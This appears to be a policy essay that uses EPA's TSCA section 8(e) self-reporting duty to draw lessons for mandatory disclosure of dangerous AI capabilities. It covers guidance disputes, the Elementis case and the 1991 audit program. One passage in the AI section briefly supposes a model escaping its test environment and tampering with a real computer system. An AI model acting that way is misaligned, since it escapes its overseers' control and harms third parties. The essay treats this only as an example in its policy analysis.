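# Lessons from chemical hazard self-reporting for mandatory disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities

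## The chemical reporting duty and its AI counterpart

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, requires chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately when they obtain information that one of their products presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty took effect on January 1, 1977. A company that files such a report, called a substantial-risk notice, is reporting on itself, because it makes or sells the product and has often paid for the study. The results are usually unpublished.

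Companies that train the most capable AI models are in a similar position, because they test their models for abilities that could help someone do severe harm and see the results before anyone else. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to require some disclosure from these companies. The chemical duty offers almost fifty years of experience with a law that relies on the maker of a product to report its hazards.

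### Why Congress wrote the duty

In the early 1970s the US government had no list of the chemicals that American companies made and used. Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016), in *Toxic Substances*, a short history for the association of former EPA staff, describe a period when reports of chemicals causing cancer reached the press almost every month. Congress began to debate a chemicals law in 1971 and passed one in 1976. According to Auer and colleagues, section 8(e) of the law responded to concern that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed what they knew about the dangers of their products. Their example is vinyl chloride, which is used to make PVC plastic and caused angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer, in workers.

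*Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005), written by critics of the industry, gives the fullest account of that story cited here. It begins in 1959, when a Dow Chemical toxicologist wrote to a counterpart at B.F. Goodrich that daily exposure at 500 parts per million, the accepted workplace limit, would probably cause "rather appreciable injury", and asked him to keep the opinion confidential. In late 1972 the industry learned in a briefing that the Italian researcher Cesare Maltoni had found liver and kidney cancers in rodents exposed to 250 parts per million. Eight months later industry representatives met government officials and did not mention Maltoni's results. The public learned of the danger in early 1974, when newspapers reported the deaths of three workers at a Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky, who had had the same liver cancer as Maltoni's rodents.

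The industry's trade association, the American Chemistry Council, rejected the commentary that contained this account. Price (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research*, called it "itself a case study in misrepresentation" and objected that it ignored recent studies of cancers outside the liver and made unsupported allegations about EPA's scientists. Those objections concern EPA's later review of the chemical, not the events of 1972 to 1974 that matter for section 8(e), when more than a year passed between the industry's briefing on the animal tumors and the news of the deaths.

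Lawmakers had other cases in mind besides vinyl chloride. *Reporting Substantial Risks Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Kahan, 1978), an article by a Washington lawyer to help companies understand their new obligations, cites a Senate report for the claim that Congress wanted to prevent risks like those of the disaster in Virginia involving the insecticide Kepone. Kahan also shows that Congress modeled the reporting duty on two earlier laws that made manufacturers give notice of dangerous defects, one on motor vehicles from 1966 and one on consumer products, and reused some of the consumer law's wording almost unchanged.

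### The sentence and its parts

Section 8(e) of the U.S. *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) is a single sentence that applies to anyone who manufactures, processes or distributes a chemical in commerce. If such a person "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents "a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment", they "shall immediately inform the Administrator", the head of the EPA. The only exception is for a person with "actual knowledge that the Administrator has been adequately informed".

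The duty took effect without any regulation from EPA. The agency published its reading of the sentence in its *Statement of Interpretation and Enforcement Policy; Notification of Substantial Risk* (1978), followed by a revised version in the Federal Register (2003), which remains its main guidance. Unlike the statute, the guidance does not bind companies, so a company can in principle argue that EPA has misread a phrase. That would be risky, because EPA also uses the guidance to decide whom to pursue.

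**Who is covered.** Importers count as manufacturers. There is no exemption for small firms, small volumes, research or production for export, according to EPA's instruction page, *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*. But an independent laboratory that runs a toxicity test has no duty to report what it finds, because it does not make or sell the chemical; its client has the duty. A company that has stopped making a chemical also need not report new information about it, according to an older EPA instruction page, *Reporting Requirements*. People who have no duty to report can still do so voluntarily, and EPA files their letters separately as "For Your Information" submissions.

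A person **"obtains"** information when they first possess it or know of it, and EPA also counts anything a prudent person in the same position would be expected to know. A company obtains information as soon as any employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it does, so the reporting period can start when a toxicologist reads an email, long before a manager knows about it. EPA first proposed an even earlier start, when information "may suggest" a substantial risk, but dropped the phrase in 1978 after numerous commenters questioned its authority to go that far.

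EPA also applied the duty to information from before 1977 if the company was still aware of it after the law took effect. Companies had argued that the law covered only new information. Kahan found no support for EPA's position in the text or the legislative history but expected courts to accept it, given the purpose of the Act. On Kahan's reading, a scientist who only vaguely remembered an old study did not have to search the files for it.

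Under the "reasonably supports the conclusion" standard, EPA tells companies not to wait for conclusive evidence, although the evidence should reliably connect the effect to the chemical. Preliminary results, draft reports and small range-finding studies can be enough. Two pieces of information that are weak on their own can also be reportable together. EPA gives the example of a group of exposed workers who feel dizzy, combined with early experimental results that point to nerve damage. To judge whether a risk is "substantial", EPA weighs the effect's seriousness against its probability, and companies have disputed the details since the 1970s.

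In 1978 EPA interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days, or about three weeks. In 2003 it extended the period to 30 calendar days, citing its experience with the notices, companies' requests for more time, and general federal paperwork rules, under which an agency should not normally demand a written answer in less than 30 days. EPA acknowledged in the Federal Register notice that the statute would have justified a shorter period. In emergencies such as a toxic spill, the company must telephone as soon as it knows.

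A company does not have to report information that EPA already has, and the agency interprets this exception broadly. Its 2003 guidance exempts information that a company obtained entirely from scientific publications, US newspapers or broadcasts, or EPA's own studies. It also exempts results that only confirm a well-established effect, and most information that the company must send to EPA under another law.

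Section 8(e) does not require a company to look for hazards or run tests. EPA's question-and-answer document, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, states that companies need not search for information or assess risk, though they cannot escape the duty through negligence or by deliberately avoiding the information. In the same Act, Congress declared that those who make and process chemicals should be responsible for developing data on them, and it gave EPA a separate power to order tests by rule. But section 8(e) covers only what a company has already learned, so a company that never tests may have little to report.

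The word "person" covers individuals as well as firms, so a chemist or plant doctor can owe the duty personally. Many companies worried that this part of EPA's 1977 proposal would lead to hasty reports and divide employees' loyalties. As a compromise, the agency lets employees discharge their duty by telling a designated company official, provided that the company has set up and publicized a procedure for this. The procedure must specify what employees should submit, how and to whom, and must mention the federal penalties for failing to report. The company must also tell the employee in writing whether it passed the information to EPA. If it did not, it must remind the employee of the right to go to EPA directly, and TSCA protects employees who do so from retaliation. Without such a procedure, an employee who tells a supervisor still owes the duty until EPA has the information. The officers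 who run the reporting system stay personally liable in either case.

The law originally allowed large penalties, which Kahan gives as up to $25,000 for each day of delay and up to a year in prison for a knowing or willful violation.

### One finding, from laboratory to EPA

In a hypothetical case, a company that sells a resin hardener hires an outside laboratory to test it on rats. On March 2 the laboratory emails the company's toxicologist preliminary results showing that a single oral dose of about 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half the animals. The laboratory has no duty to tell EPA. Because the toxicologist understands what the number means, the company has now obtained the information and must get a notice to EPA by April 1.

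Deciding whether this result is reportable is fairly easy because EPA publishes a table for lethal doses. Most kinds of harm have no such table. If the lethal dose by mouth is below 50 milligrams per kilogram, the chemical is highly toxic and the company should report the result regardless of how many people might be exposed. Between 50 and 500, the decision depends on exposure. Above 500, the result is not reportable. The toxicologist searches the literature, finds nothing on the hardener, and completes their part by filling in the company's internal form and sending it to the designated official.

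Under EPA's guidance, the official can't wait for the laboratory's final report, due in May, because preliminary results count. But the company can file without conceding anything. Kahan obtained early notices under the Freedom of Information Act and found that one frequent filer, Velsicol Chemical, routinely added that it made no judgment on whether its studies contained substantial-risk information. Our imaginary company adds the same disclaimer. Its notice, filed through EPA's electronic system in the last week of March, identifies the chemical, summarizes the deaths, and names the source of the data. The company then submits the final report as a supplement within 30 days of receiving it.

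EPA then gives each notice a modest initial review, which it describes in its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*, a document that justifies the paperwork to the White House budget office. Staff spend an average of 7.1 hours on the initial handling of each electronic notice, including a "screening level evaluation" of the data. This evaluation is not a risk assessment, and the screeners do not consider other toxicity studies of the same chemical or how much of it people encounter. Staff use the result to decide which cases deserve a closer look and which to refer to another office or agency. Whatever the company has not claimed as a trade secret goes into ChemView, EPA's public database.

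The notice may later contribute to a public advisory, an order for more tests or a restriction on the chemical. EPA may also take no further action, because receiving a notice does not oblige it to regulate. According to EPA, some companies have reported acting on their own results by changing labels, warning workers and customers, or halting production.

### The scale of reporting

EPA received and screened 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, a little over 500 a year on average. The flow was uneven, and the total includes the late studies that companies submitted under a special audit program that began in 1991. From 2022 to 2024, the agency received an average of 552 submissions a year, up from 343 in its previous estimate. These came from about 35 submitters a year, who sent roughly 16 each.

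EPA attributes the small number of submitters to the cost of testing. Most notices report toxicity tests, and large and medium-sized companies are the ones that can afford them. The figures therefore reflect who tests as well as who complies. They cannot show how many reportable findings companies withheld, and a rise from 343 to 552 could reflect more testing, more caution or more hazardous products. Voluntary submissions add only about five a year, but most holders of unpublished test data are already subject to the reporting duty.

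### Findings and incidents in AI

The nearest equivalent of the chemical manufacturer is the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for who counts as one, for example by the computing power used in training. The equivalent of the toxicity test is the capability evaluation, in which the developer or an outside group gives a model a set of tasks and measures how well it does. The tasks might be to find and exploit flaws in software, or to guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards to learn what it could do if someone got around them.

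A dangerous-capability finding is evidence, usually from a test, that a model could materially help someone cause severe harm or could cause it by its own actions. For example, a developer might ask two groups of people without laboratory training to plan the production of a dangerous virus, one with help from an unreleased model and the other with only a search engine. If the group with the model does far better, the developer has a dangerous-capability finding, even though nobody has been harmed and the model may never be released.

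An incident is something that has happened with a model, such as a customer using it in an attack on a hospital's computers or a thief copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Legal definitions of an incident differ between statutes. A test can produce both a finding and an incident, for example if a model escapes from its test environment and tampers with somebody's real computer system.

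In the vinyl chloride case, the tumors Maltoni found in animals were a finding, and the deaths in Louisville were an incident. Section 8(e) covers both, allowing 30 days to report a laboratory result and requiring a telephone call for an emergency. AI statutes differ on which events must be reported. The choice matters because a rule that covers only incidents would have let the industry withhold the 1972 animal results.

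The chemical record can help answer four questions about any such duty for AI. What must a company report when its own staff judge whether a result is bad enough? Who would discover an unreported finding if the only people who know of it are those who did not report it? What would lead a company that has missed the deadline to report anyway, when filing would incriminate it? Who reads the reports that arrive?

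## The dispute over what counts as a substantial risk

Under section 8(e), a company's own toxicologists and managers decide whether a result is bad enough to report. Since 1978, EPA has issued guidance on how to decide, in a policy statement, a reporting guide, two drafts and a final revision, and it promised another draft for 2026. The basic definition of substantial risk has hardly changed. Companies and the agency have mostly fought over how much room it leaves for judgment, and over who bears the consequences when their judgments differ.

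### The two-part test of 1978

In its 1978 policy statement, EPA defined a substantial risk as "a risk of considerable concern" and told companies to weigh the seriousness of the effect against its probability. Companies could not count the chemical's usefulness, or the cost of restricting it, as a reason not to report. EPA judges probability largely by exposure, meaning whether people or wildlife are likely to come into contact with the chemical, and with how much of it.

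EPA gave exposure little weight for the gravest effects on people, which it listed as cancer, birth defects, mutations, death, and serious or prolonged incapacitation. If a study linked a chemical to one of these, "the mere fact" that the chemical was in commerce was enough evidence of exposure. For environmental effects, a company had to report only if there were also signs of significant exposure, such as high production or a tendency to persist.

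EPA said it presumed exposure because these effects are so serious. Its replies to public comments contain what seems to me a better reason. Some commenters wanted the test to consider how people use a chemical and to distinguish normal from abnormal use. EPA answered that what counts as normal use often depends on knowing the risks. Workers who think a solvent is harmless, for example, may handle it with bare hands. A company that estimates exposure before anyone knows of the hazard is therefore estimating how people behave without a warning.

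Commenters won some narrower points. They objected to the proposal that companies report "any instance" of cancer in people, because chemical workers, like everyone else, develop cancers of unknown cause. EPA agreed that a single human case would be reportable only if the evidence strongly implicated one chemical or a few. Commenters also asked about the Ames test, which looks for mutations in bacteria and whose meaning was then much debated. EPA let companies consider whether other evidence supported the results of such in vitro tests, which are done on cells or microbes outside a living animal, before deciding whether to report them.

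In its 1978 statement, EPA allowed companies to consider corroborating information before reporting only in cases it specified. The only designed studies it specified were in vitro tests. This matters for the later dispute because the allowance did not cover animal experiments.

### The quarrel of 1991

In February 1991 EPA announced the Compliance Audit Program, a one-time offer of fixed, capped penalties for companies that searched their files and turned in overdue studies. In the announcement, *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), EPA complained that in recent enforcement cases it had found companies "wrongly discounting" evidence of serious health effects through weight-of-evidence assessments, in which a toxicologist judges all the evidence on a hazard together and may conclude that one alarming study means little.

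EPA gave examples of results that companies should consider for immediate reporting without this further step. One was a significant increase in tumors in an animal study, even if the tumors were benign. Another was an increase in birth defects or other serious reproductive effects in animals, no matter how sick the mothers were. The last was a serious toxic effect of a chemical still in research and development, even if the company believed nobody was exposed to it.

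Toxicologists ordinarily weigh a new study against the rest of the evidence, and they could have good reasons for discounting such results. A dose that poisons a pregnant rat can harm her litter indirectly, so the damage may be weak evidence of harm at doses that leave the mother healthy. Tumors at a very high dose in one strain of rat may not predict cancer in people.

EPA objected to companies weighing the risk themselves before they reported. The agency argued that TSCA made it responsible for risk assessments, some of them national in scope, and that it needed current hazard data to set priorities. A company that withholds a study because its own assessment was reassuring prevents anyone else from checking that assessment, even though the company sells the chemical and so has an interest in finding it safe.

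This account of the companies' position comes from EPA's summary. Over the previous year, some companies had alleged that the agency had changed its interpretation of section 8(e), exposing them to liability that nobody had foreseen. They also said that EPA's very high penalties discouraged them from auditing their old studies. The worry about penalties is understandable, because at the original statutory maximum of $25,000 a day, withholding one study for a year could in theory cost more than $9 million. A company might have shelved that study in 1982 because a toxicologist sincerely thought the tumors it reported were irrelevant to people.

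EPA denied any change, and the 1978 statement supports that denial on animal tumors. The statement named cancer as an effect for which exposure needed little weight, told companies not to wait for conclusive evidence, and restricted the search for corroborating information. Companies could cite its instruction to consider whether a study contained "reliable evidence" tying the effect to the chemical. But that instruction concerns the study's quality, and a well-run experiment can satisfy it even if its relevance to people is doubtful.

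The companies had a stronger case on research chemicals. In 1978 EPA had tied its presumption of exposure to a chemical being "in commerce", in a sentence that did not mention research. EPA's definitions treated making a chemical for product research as a commercial purpose, so a careful lawyer could have inferred that the presumption covered research chemicals. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991), published that June, made this explicit by adding "including chemicals at the research and development stage" in parentheses after the reference to commerce. The guide's index of earlier EPA comments on individual notices has a heading for research chemicals, so the agency had addressed the subject before, but a company would have had to search volumes of status reports to find those comments.

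EPA's wording shifted slightly even during 1991. In February it wrote that a decision to report should not focus "to any great extent, if at all" on whether the information was conclusive. By June it wrote that the decision should "not focus at all" on that. The change suggests that the agency was still working out how firmly to state its existing interpretation, though I would not call the June wording a new interpretation.

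The June guide was more practical than the February notice. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade group, had supplied toxicological case studies, and EPA commented on whether a company should report each one. The guide also gave numerical guidance on lethal doses and ruled out some kinds of evidence. For example, a computer model built on a theoretical worst case of exposure was not enough by itself to require a report.

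### Rat tumors and a chemical nobody is exposed to

Suppose that in the summer of 1991 a company is developing a flame retardant. Four chemists have made a few kilograms under fume hoods, and the company has sold none. It pays for a two-year feeding study in rats. Liver tumors, all benign, develop in 2 of the 50 untreated rats and 11 of the 50 rats on the highest dose. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in fewer than 2 of every 100 such experiments.

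The company's toxicologist writes a memo recommending against a report. The tumors are benign and appeared only at a dose far above any a person would encounter, earlier tests found no sign that the chemical damages DNA, and the chemical never leaves the laboratory. The toxicologist concludes that the weight of the evidence does not indicate a substantial risk.

On EPA's reading, none of these arguments justifies withholding the study. EPA counts benign tumors as evidence of cancer for this purpose. The increase is statistically significant, so the company should not use the negative DNA tests or the high dose to explain it away. EPA presumes exposure because the effect is cancer, even for research chemicals. The notice must reach EPA within 15 working days under the deadline then in force, and the company can include every argument from the memo in the notice.

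The company's best reply is that a risk requires both a hazard and somebody exposed to it. If the chance of exposure is close to zero, so is the risk, however severe the tumors, and Congress wrote "substantial risk" into the law, not "substantial hazard". I think that is right as a matter of ordinary language. But the premise that exposure is so unlikely is weak, because four chemists handle the substance and the company is developing it to sell. The study could be years old by the time the company's belief about exposure turns out to be wrong.

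Under a presumption like this, some notices will concern chemicals that their makers abandon a month later, and EPA's staff will have to screen those too. In 1991 EPA preferred that extra work to relying on each company's view of who might be exposed.

### Twelve years without guidance on contamination

The 1991 audit exposed a different problem with the 1978 statement. Sometimes a company finds a chemical it already knows is toxic in an unexpected place, such as groundwater near a plant. EPA's guidance for such cases called for reports of "widespread and previously unsuspected distribution in environmental media" but did not mention whether the chemical was likely to cause harm.

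After companies considering the audit raised questions, EPA suspended this part of its guidance on June 20, 1991, along with the part on emergency contamination. Until EPA revised the guidance, companies were to follow the language of the statute, so a company deciding whether to report a contaminated well had to interpret the words "substantial risk" itself.

In a July 1993 draft, EPA (1993) admitted that the suspended passage on widespread contamination had been "of limited use" and could have led companies to report too much. It proposed a sliding scale in which the more toxic the chemical, the less contamination it would take to make a finding reportable. Its examples of "widespread" contamination included a chemical's presence in a product on the market, three or more reports of contamination at different sites, and a chemical's presence in both soil and groundwater.

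Companies wanted numerical thresholds for reporting. Some suggested that they should never have to report releases below the legal limits EPA had already set for certain chemicals in drinking water. The agency considered using quantities or concentrations of particular chemicals as benchmarks but rejected them for the time being. It reasoned that the same concentration could pose a radically different risk in different circumstances, so no number fixed in advance could determine which risks were substantial. It also held that contamination below a drinking-water limit might sometimes be reportable.

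A revised draft followed in 1995. According to EPA, it drew 22 further comments, and industry generally supported the changes. From 1996 the agency and industry worked on a question-and-answer document to go with the new policy. They had not finished it when EPA published the final guidance on June 3, 2003, almost exactly twelve years after the suspension.

The final version, EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), still left the decision to report a matter of judgment. It kept the general 1978 definition of a substantial risk as a risk of considerable concern. The "mere presence" of a chemical in the environment is not reportable. A company must report when it learns of widespread, previously unsuspected contamination by a chemical known to cause serious harm and has information that significant or widespread exposure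 has occurred or is substantially likely. The largest practical change was probably the longer reporting deadline of 30 days.

### Elementis Chromium and the hazard EPA already knew about

Companies need not report results that only confirm a well-established effect, but it can be hard to tell when a study does only that, because almost any new study differs from the old ones in some way.

The June 1991 guide told companies to compare details including the dose, the species, the route of exposure, and how quickly and severely the effect appeared. A study provided new information if it found a known effect at a lower dose or confirmed an effect that scientists had only suspected. The 1993 draft added worked examples. In one, a chemical painted on the skin of mice is already known to cause skin tumors, and a company then finds the same tumors in rats. The company must consider reporting them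 because nobody had established the effect in rats. In another, bone tumors that previously took two years to develop appear after 12 to 18 months, which also counts as new information.

This question decided the case of Elementis Chromium, a manufacturer that had a study of lung cancer among workers exposed to hexavalent chromium. The industry had commissioned the study, which was completed in 2002. In September 2010, EPA filed a complaint against Elementis for failing to report it. According to Wastewater Digest, which drew on EPA's account, the agency argued that the study filled a gap in the scientific literature on the relation between hexavalent chromium and respiratory cancer in modern production plants.

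EPA's chief administrative law judge, Susan Biro, heard expert witnesses from both sides in December 2011. On November 12, 2013, she ruled against Elementis and imposed a penalty of $2,571,800. Keller and Heckman, in *Environmental Appeals Board Decision in the Elementis Case*, called the ruling controversial. Elementis appealed to the Environmental Appeals Board, a tribunal within EPA that reviews such decisions.

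On March 13, 2015, the Environmental Appeals Board reversed the ruling against Elementis in *In re Elementis Chromium, Inc* (2015), and the company owed nothing. Elementis had challenged both the duty to report and the timing of the complaint before two judges, Leslye Fraser and Kathie Stein. It argued that EPA had sued too late, since a general federal limit of five years applies to penalties like this one and almost eight had passed since 2002. The Board rejected the timing defense. As Smith, Gambrell & Russell explain in *EPA Environmental Appeals Board*, the ruling indicates that failure to report is a continuing violation, so the five-year limit does not protect a company that still has not reported.

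Bloomberg Law's *$2.57 Million Elementis Penalty Reversed In Decision on Hexavalent Chromium Study* (2015) reports that the Board ruled for Elementis because EPA already knew that hexavalent chromium could cause lung cancer at a lower cumulative dose than the study had shown. A cumulative dose adds up a worker's exposure over time, so a low concentration over many years can equal a high concentration over a few. Finding cancer at a higher cumulative dose therefore did not make the chemical look any more dangerous.

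That follows the 1991 guide fairly closely, because the guide listed a lower dose as one sign that information was new. The enforcement office focused instead on the kind of plant. I have some sympathy for its view. A regulator that knows a chemical causes cancer may still want to know whether workers in modern factories are getting cancer, and the same guide treated newly discovered exposure to a known toxicant as a possible reason to report. But a company could not have learned from the guide's list of differences that a known hazard would count as new because it occurred in a modern plant.

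Bell suggested in *Environmental Appeals Board Issues Major Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) 8(e) Decision* that this was perhaps the first reported decision to examine liability under section 8(e) at such length. It came 38 years after the duty took effect. For most of that time, a company that disagreed with EPA's guidance had little case law to test its view against. EPA's own enforcement lawyers and appeals board disagreed in this case about whether a cancer study was reportable, so it is hard to blame companies for being unsure what they had to report.

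### The revision promised for 2026

EPA now agrees that its guidance needs work. In its latest supporting statement to the White House budget office, EPA called its published guidance, which it had not updated in more than 20 years, "out-of-date" and promised a draft revision for public comment in 2026. The statement is a routine filing for which the agency asks companies what they think of the paperwork.

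EPA's *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal* reproduces complaints from 3M, which files these notices. 3M said the guidance was scattered across Federal Register notices, a reporting guide and lists of frequently asked questions, some of which EPA had "rescinded, reinstated, and modified over time". It asked for a single current document and for regulations. EPA accepted the first request. It said it could put its preferences into procedural rules but was not doing so now, so the new document will presumably be guidance too.

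Even which guidance documents apply is somewhat unclear. An older EPA web page, *Guidance Documents*, describes the 2003 and 2005 notices as superseding everything earlier and the June 1991 guide as a historical reference. Yet 3M told the agency that much of its guidance on toxicology studies is still based on the 1991 guide.

3M also asked whether and how companies should evaluate the results of tests that do not use animals when deciding what to report. Regulators call these tests new approach methodologies, and they include tests on cultured cells and computer predictions. Much of EPA's guidance is written for experiments in which a rat gets a dose and then develops a tumor or dies. A cell test may show only that a chemical switches on a process that sometimes leads to disease. EPA answered that it would consider the matter in the revision. The question is becoming more pressing because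 the agency has committed to supporting these methods and relying less on animal tests.

The dispute could return as cell tests replace animal tests. In 1978 EPA let companies look for supporting evidence before they reported an in vitro result. If it keeps that rule, companies will weigh the evidence themselves in many more cases, a practice EPA objected to in 1991. If it instead asks for every positive cell test, it may receive a great many notices about chemicals that harm nobody. I don't know which EPA will choose, and its replies to 3M don't indicate either.

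On contamination, 3M repeated the request that EPA turned down in 1993. It called the factors in the 2003 guidance subjective, said that "reasonable minds can differ" about them, and asked EPA to use 22 years of notices to set clearer thresholds. EPA said it would review past submissions and consider the suggestion. In a May 2026 client presentation, the law firm Keller and Heckman (2026) listed contamination thresholds and non-animal tests as the two subjects the agency planned to address.

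EPA (2026) announced in April that it had sent its renewal request to the budget office, and it accepted comments until May 26. Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026) reported that attorneys saw a chance to ask EPA to clear up ambiguities. As of early December, there was no sign that EPA had released the promised draft, and less than a month remained on its schedule.

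### A broad standard or a fixed list

The thresholds 3M requested would be closer to a fixed list, which has advantages. A company can check a lethal dose against EPA's table in a few minutes, and an inspector can do the same years later and reach the same answer without asking what a toxicologist believed at the time. Companies that feared penalties for old judgments in 1991 would have had less to fear under a list, but also fewer excuses for not reporting.

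EPA estimates that each notice takes a company about 45 hours of managers' time to review and evaluate the data, plus 4 hours of training. Including clerical work, an electronic notice costs about $5,100. This estimate leaves out the time companies spend on results they decide not to report.

But a numerical threshold works well only where one number captures most of what matters, as it does for a lethal dose. EPA's 1993 argument still seems sound to me for contamination, where the danger depends on who drinks the water and for how long. A fixed threshold also gives a company a reason to stop investigating once its results are safely outside the reporting range.

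In practice EPA has mixed the two approaches. It uses something close to a list for cancer and birth defects and a table for lethal doses, and it leaves most other cases to judgment. A revised guide with recent examples would help make this clearer. Still, the broad wording that Congress wrote in 1976 can cover cell tests invented since, while the table of lethal doses will become less useful as laboratories stop dosing rats.

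## The 1991 audit program and the 11,000 late studies

By early 1991, EPA wanted the studies it believed companies had wrongly discounted but had no practical way to find them in company files. Under the Compliance Audit Program, EPA told companies in advance how much it would charge for each late study and promised not to charge more.

### From registration to consent order

A company entered the program by signing an agreement, which EPA had printed in full in its February announcement. EPA countersigned it and returned a copy with an identification number for all later paperwork. By signing, the company promised to audit its files and gave up its right to a hearing on any legal or factual issue that came out of the audit.

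The company then compared its old studies with EPA's 1978 policy statement. It submitted the ones it judged reportable and kept the rest. EPA therefore still relied on companies' judgment, even though it had just accused some of them of misusing it.

Companies sent EPA three copies of each study, with a cover letter that identified the chemical and summarized the harmful effect. EPA did not require them to state when they had obtained the study or why it was late. Companies also sorted their submissions into studies of effects in humans and all others, because the penalty per study differed between the two groups. EPA kept the right to challenge the sorting.

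At the end of the search, the company sent EPA a final report that listed every submitted study by title. This list was the definitive record of what the company had turned in. An official with authority to settle claims for the company had to sign the report and certify that it was "true, accurate, and complete". EPA then drew up a consent agreement and consent order stating the total penalty, and the company had 30 days to pay. A company that could not afford the penalty could ask EPA to take that into account if it sent evidence with the final report.

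Companies paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to $1 million per company. In return, EPA settled all its civil and administrative claims over the submitted studies, but it made no promise about criminal charges.

If a company left a study in its files and EPA later decided it should have been submitted, EPA could apply its ordinary penalty policy to that study, without the $1 million cap. EPA also warned companies outside the program that it intended to "actively pursue" violations.

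### The changes of April and June

In one clause of the February agreement, both sides agreed that every submitted study was a violation of the law. Companies had good reason to dislike this clause. A company that turned in 200 studies would have conceded 200 violations, and a worker suing it over an illness might have used that concession to support the case.

EPA dropped the clause in April after hearing from the industry. Under EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991), a company "neither admits nor denies" a violation but still pays a penalty for each study. EPA also agreed that if the company broke the reporting rule again, all its submissions would count as one prior violation. Companies with large backlogs had worried about starting with a long record, because repeat offenders pay more.

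In June EPA added a lower penalty of $5,000 for reportable studies that it already had. Some companies had sent in a study under another environmental law, or as a voluntary "For Your Information" letter, but had missed the section 8(e) deadline. They could list those studies instead of sending them again, and EPA could later ask for copies to check that they belonged on the list.

EPA also moved the registration deadline from May 2, 1991, to June 18 and then to July 1. In April it moved the end of the audit from October 29, 1991, to February 28, 1992, and let companies ask for more time. It said it would view requests favorably from companies with a great many records and unfavorably from companies that had submitted nothing by late November.

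The part of the program covering toxicity studies closed on October 30, 1992, a year later than first planned, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson, 1994). EPA had postponed the search for contamination records until six months after it issued new guidance on them, which it did not do until 2003.

### The price of a late study

A company that submitted only animal studies, at $6,000 each, reached the $1 million cap at the 167th and paid nothing for any after that. If it submitted 1,000, it paid an average of $1,000 each. A company that submitted only human studies reached the cap at the 67th.

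EPA's penalty policy, which sets how much enforcement staff should ask for, is a more realistic comparison for the $6,000 than the statutory maximum. The maximum for a single day of delay was $25,000, more than four times as much, but EPA rarely had reason to seek it.

The version of the policy in force in 1991 dated from May 1987. The later *The Enforcement Response Policy for Reporting and Recordkeeping Rules and Requirements* (EPA, 1999) includes the rates for violations before 1997. The penalty for an unreported animal study is $17,000 for the first day and one-thirtieth of that, about $567, for each further day. For a human study, it is $25,000 for the first day and about $833 for each further day. EPA limits the number of days it charges for other kinds of late report, but not for Section 8(e) reports, because it considers that the harm continues until the company reports.

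For one study that is 3,601 days late, or nearly ten years, the alternatives compare as follows.

| Type of study | Audit program | Penalty policy, company comes forward | Penalty policy, EPA finds the study | Statutory maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | $6,000 | $1,028,500 | $2,057,000 | $90,025,000 |
| Human | $15,000 | $1,512,500 | $3,025,000 | $90,025,000 |

The third column assumes that the company reports promptly after realizing its mistake, which halves the penalty. Versions of the policy before 1999 treated voluntary disclosure differently, so the two middle columns show only roughly what companies faced in 1991. The policy also counts violations by type of effect and by chemical, while the program charged per study.

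Even so, on these figures, a company that came forward on its own with a single ten-year-old animal study would have owed more than the most the program would charge a company, however many studies it submitted. In the 1999 policy, $6,000 is the first-day penalty for an animal study that arrives less than a month late, so the program charged about as much for a study from 1977 as a company would otherwise pay for being a day or two late.

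### How many studies arrived

The program is usually said to have brought in about 11,000 studies, four times as many as EPA had received in the previous fifteen years, but neither number has a confirmed source. Hathaway and colleagues, who wrote soon after the toxicity phase ended, reported only "thousands" of studies from about 125 registered companies. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, the agency's latest filing with the White House budget office, describes the program briefly and records settlements with 123 companies by 1996, but does not give the number of studies they submitted.

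The figure of 11,000 is plausible. Subtracting 11,000 audit submissions from EPA's count of 25,222 notices since 1977 leaves about 14,200, or 290 a year. That fits reasonably well with a slow start and the later estimate of 343 a year. The check is rough because one notice can contain more than one study.

The claim that 11,000 was four times the earlier total is harder to believe, because it would mean that EPA had received about 2,750 studies before the program. In June 1991, EPA's first six volumes of reports on individual notices covered only 778 notices, with a seventh volume due that summer. Companies had also sent in more than 800 voluntary letters. Together these fall well short of 2,750, although whoever first made the comparison may have counted individual studies and follow-up reports. If the 11,000 is right and the comparison is with notices alone, the increase was probably much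 more than fourfold.

The total of the penalties is also unconfirmed, but with 123 companies and a cap of $1 million each, it cannot have exceeded $123 million. If the 11,000 studies had been spread evenly, each company would have submitted about 89, and at $6,000 per study the total would have been $66 million. The studies were surely spread less evenly, since large companies do most of the testing, and the cap would have reduced those companies' penalties. For example, ten companies that had each submitted 600 animal studies would have paid a total of $10 million instead of $36 million.

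### Concealment, disagreement or caution

One explanation for the 11,000 late studies is that companies knowingly broke the law by hiding them. By 1991 the reporting duty was 14 years old, and EPA had already enforced it against companies. According to its June 1991 guide, almost all of its formal enforcement actions under section 8(e) concerned animal findings that companies had reported late.

Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that environmental law often deters companies from volunteering bad news, because regulators are more likely to respond with fines and restrictions than with rewards. That would help explain why thousands of studies appeared when EPA reduced the penalties for disclosing them.

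But this shows only that companies had the studies and could find them, not what a toxicologist thought on first reading one in 1983. EPA might have learned more by asking for the date of each study and the reason for the delay, but because the penalty was flat, neither affected it. After April, EPA did not collect admissions either.

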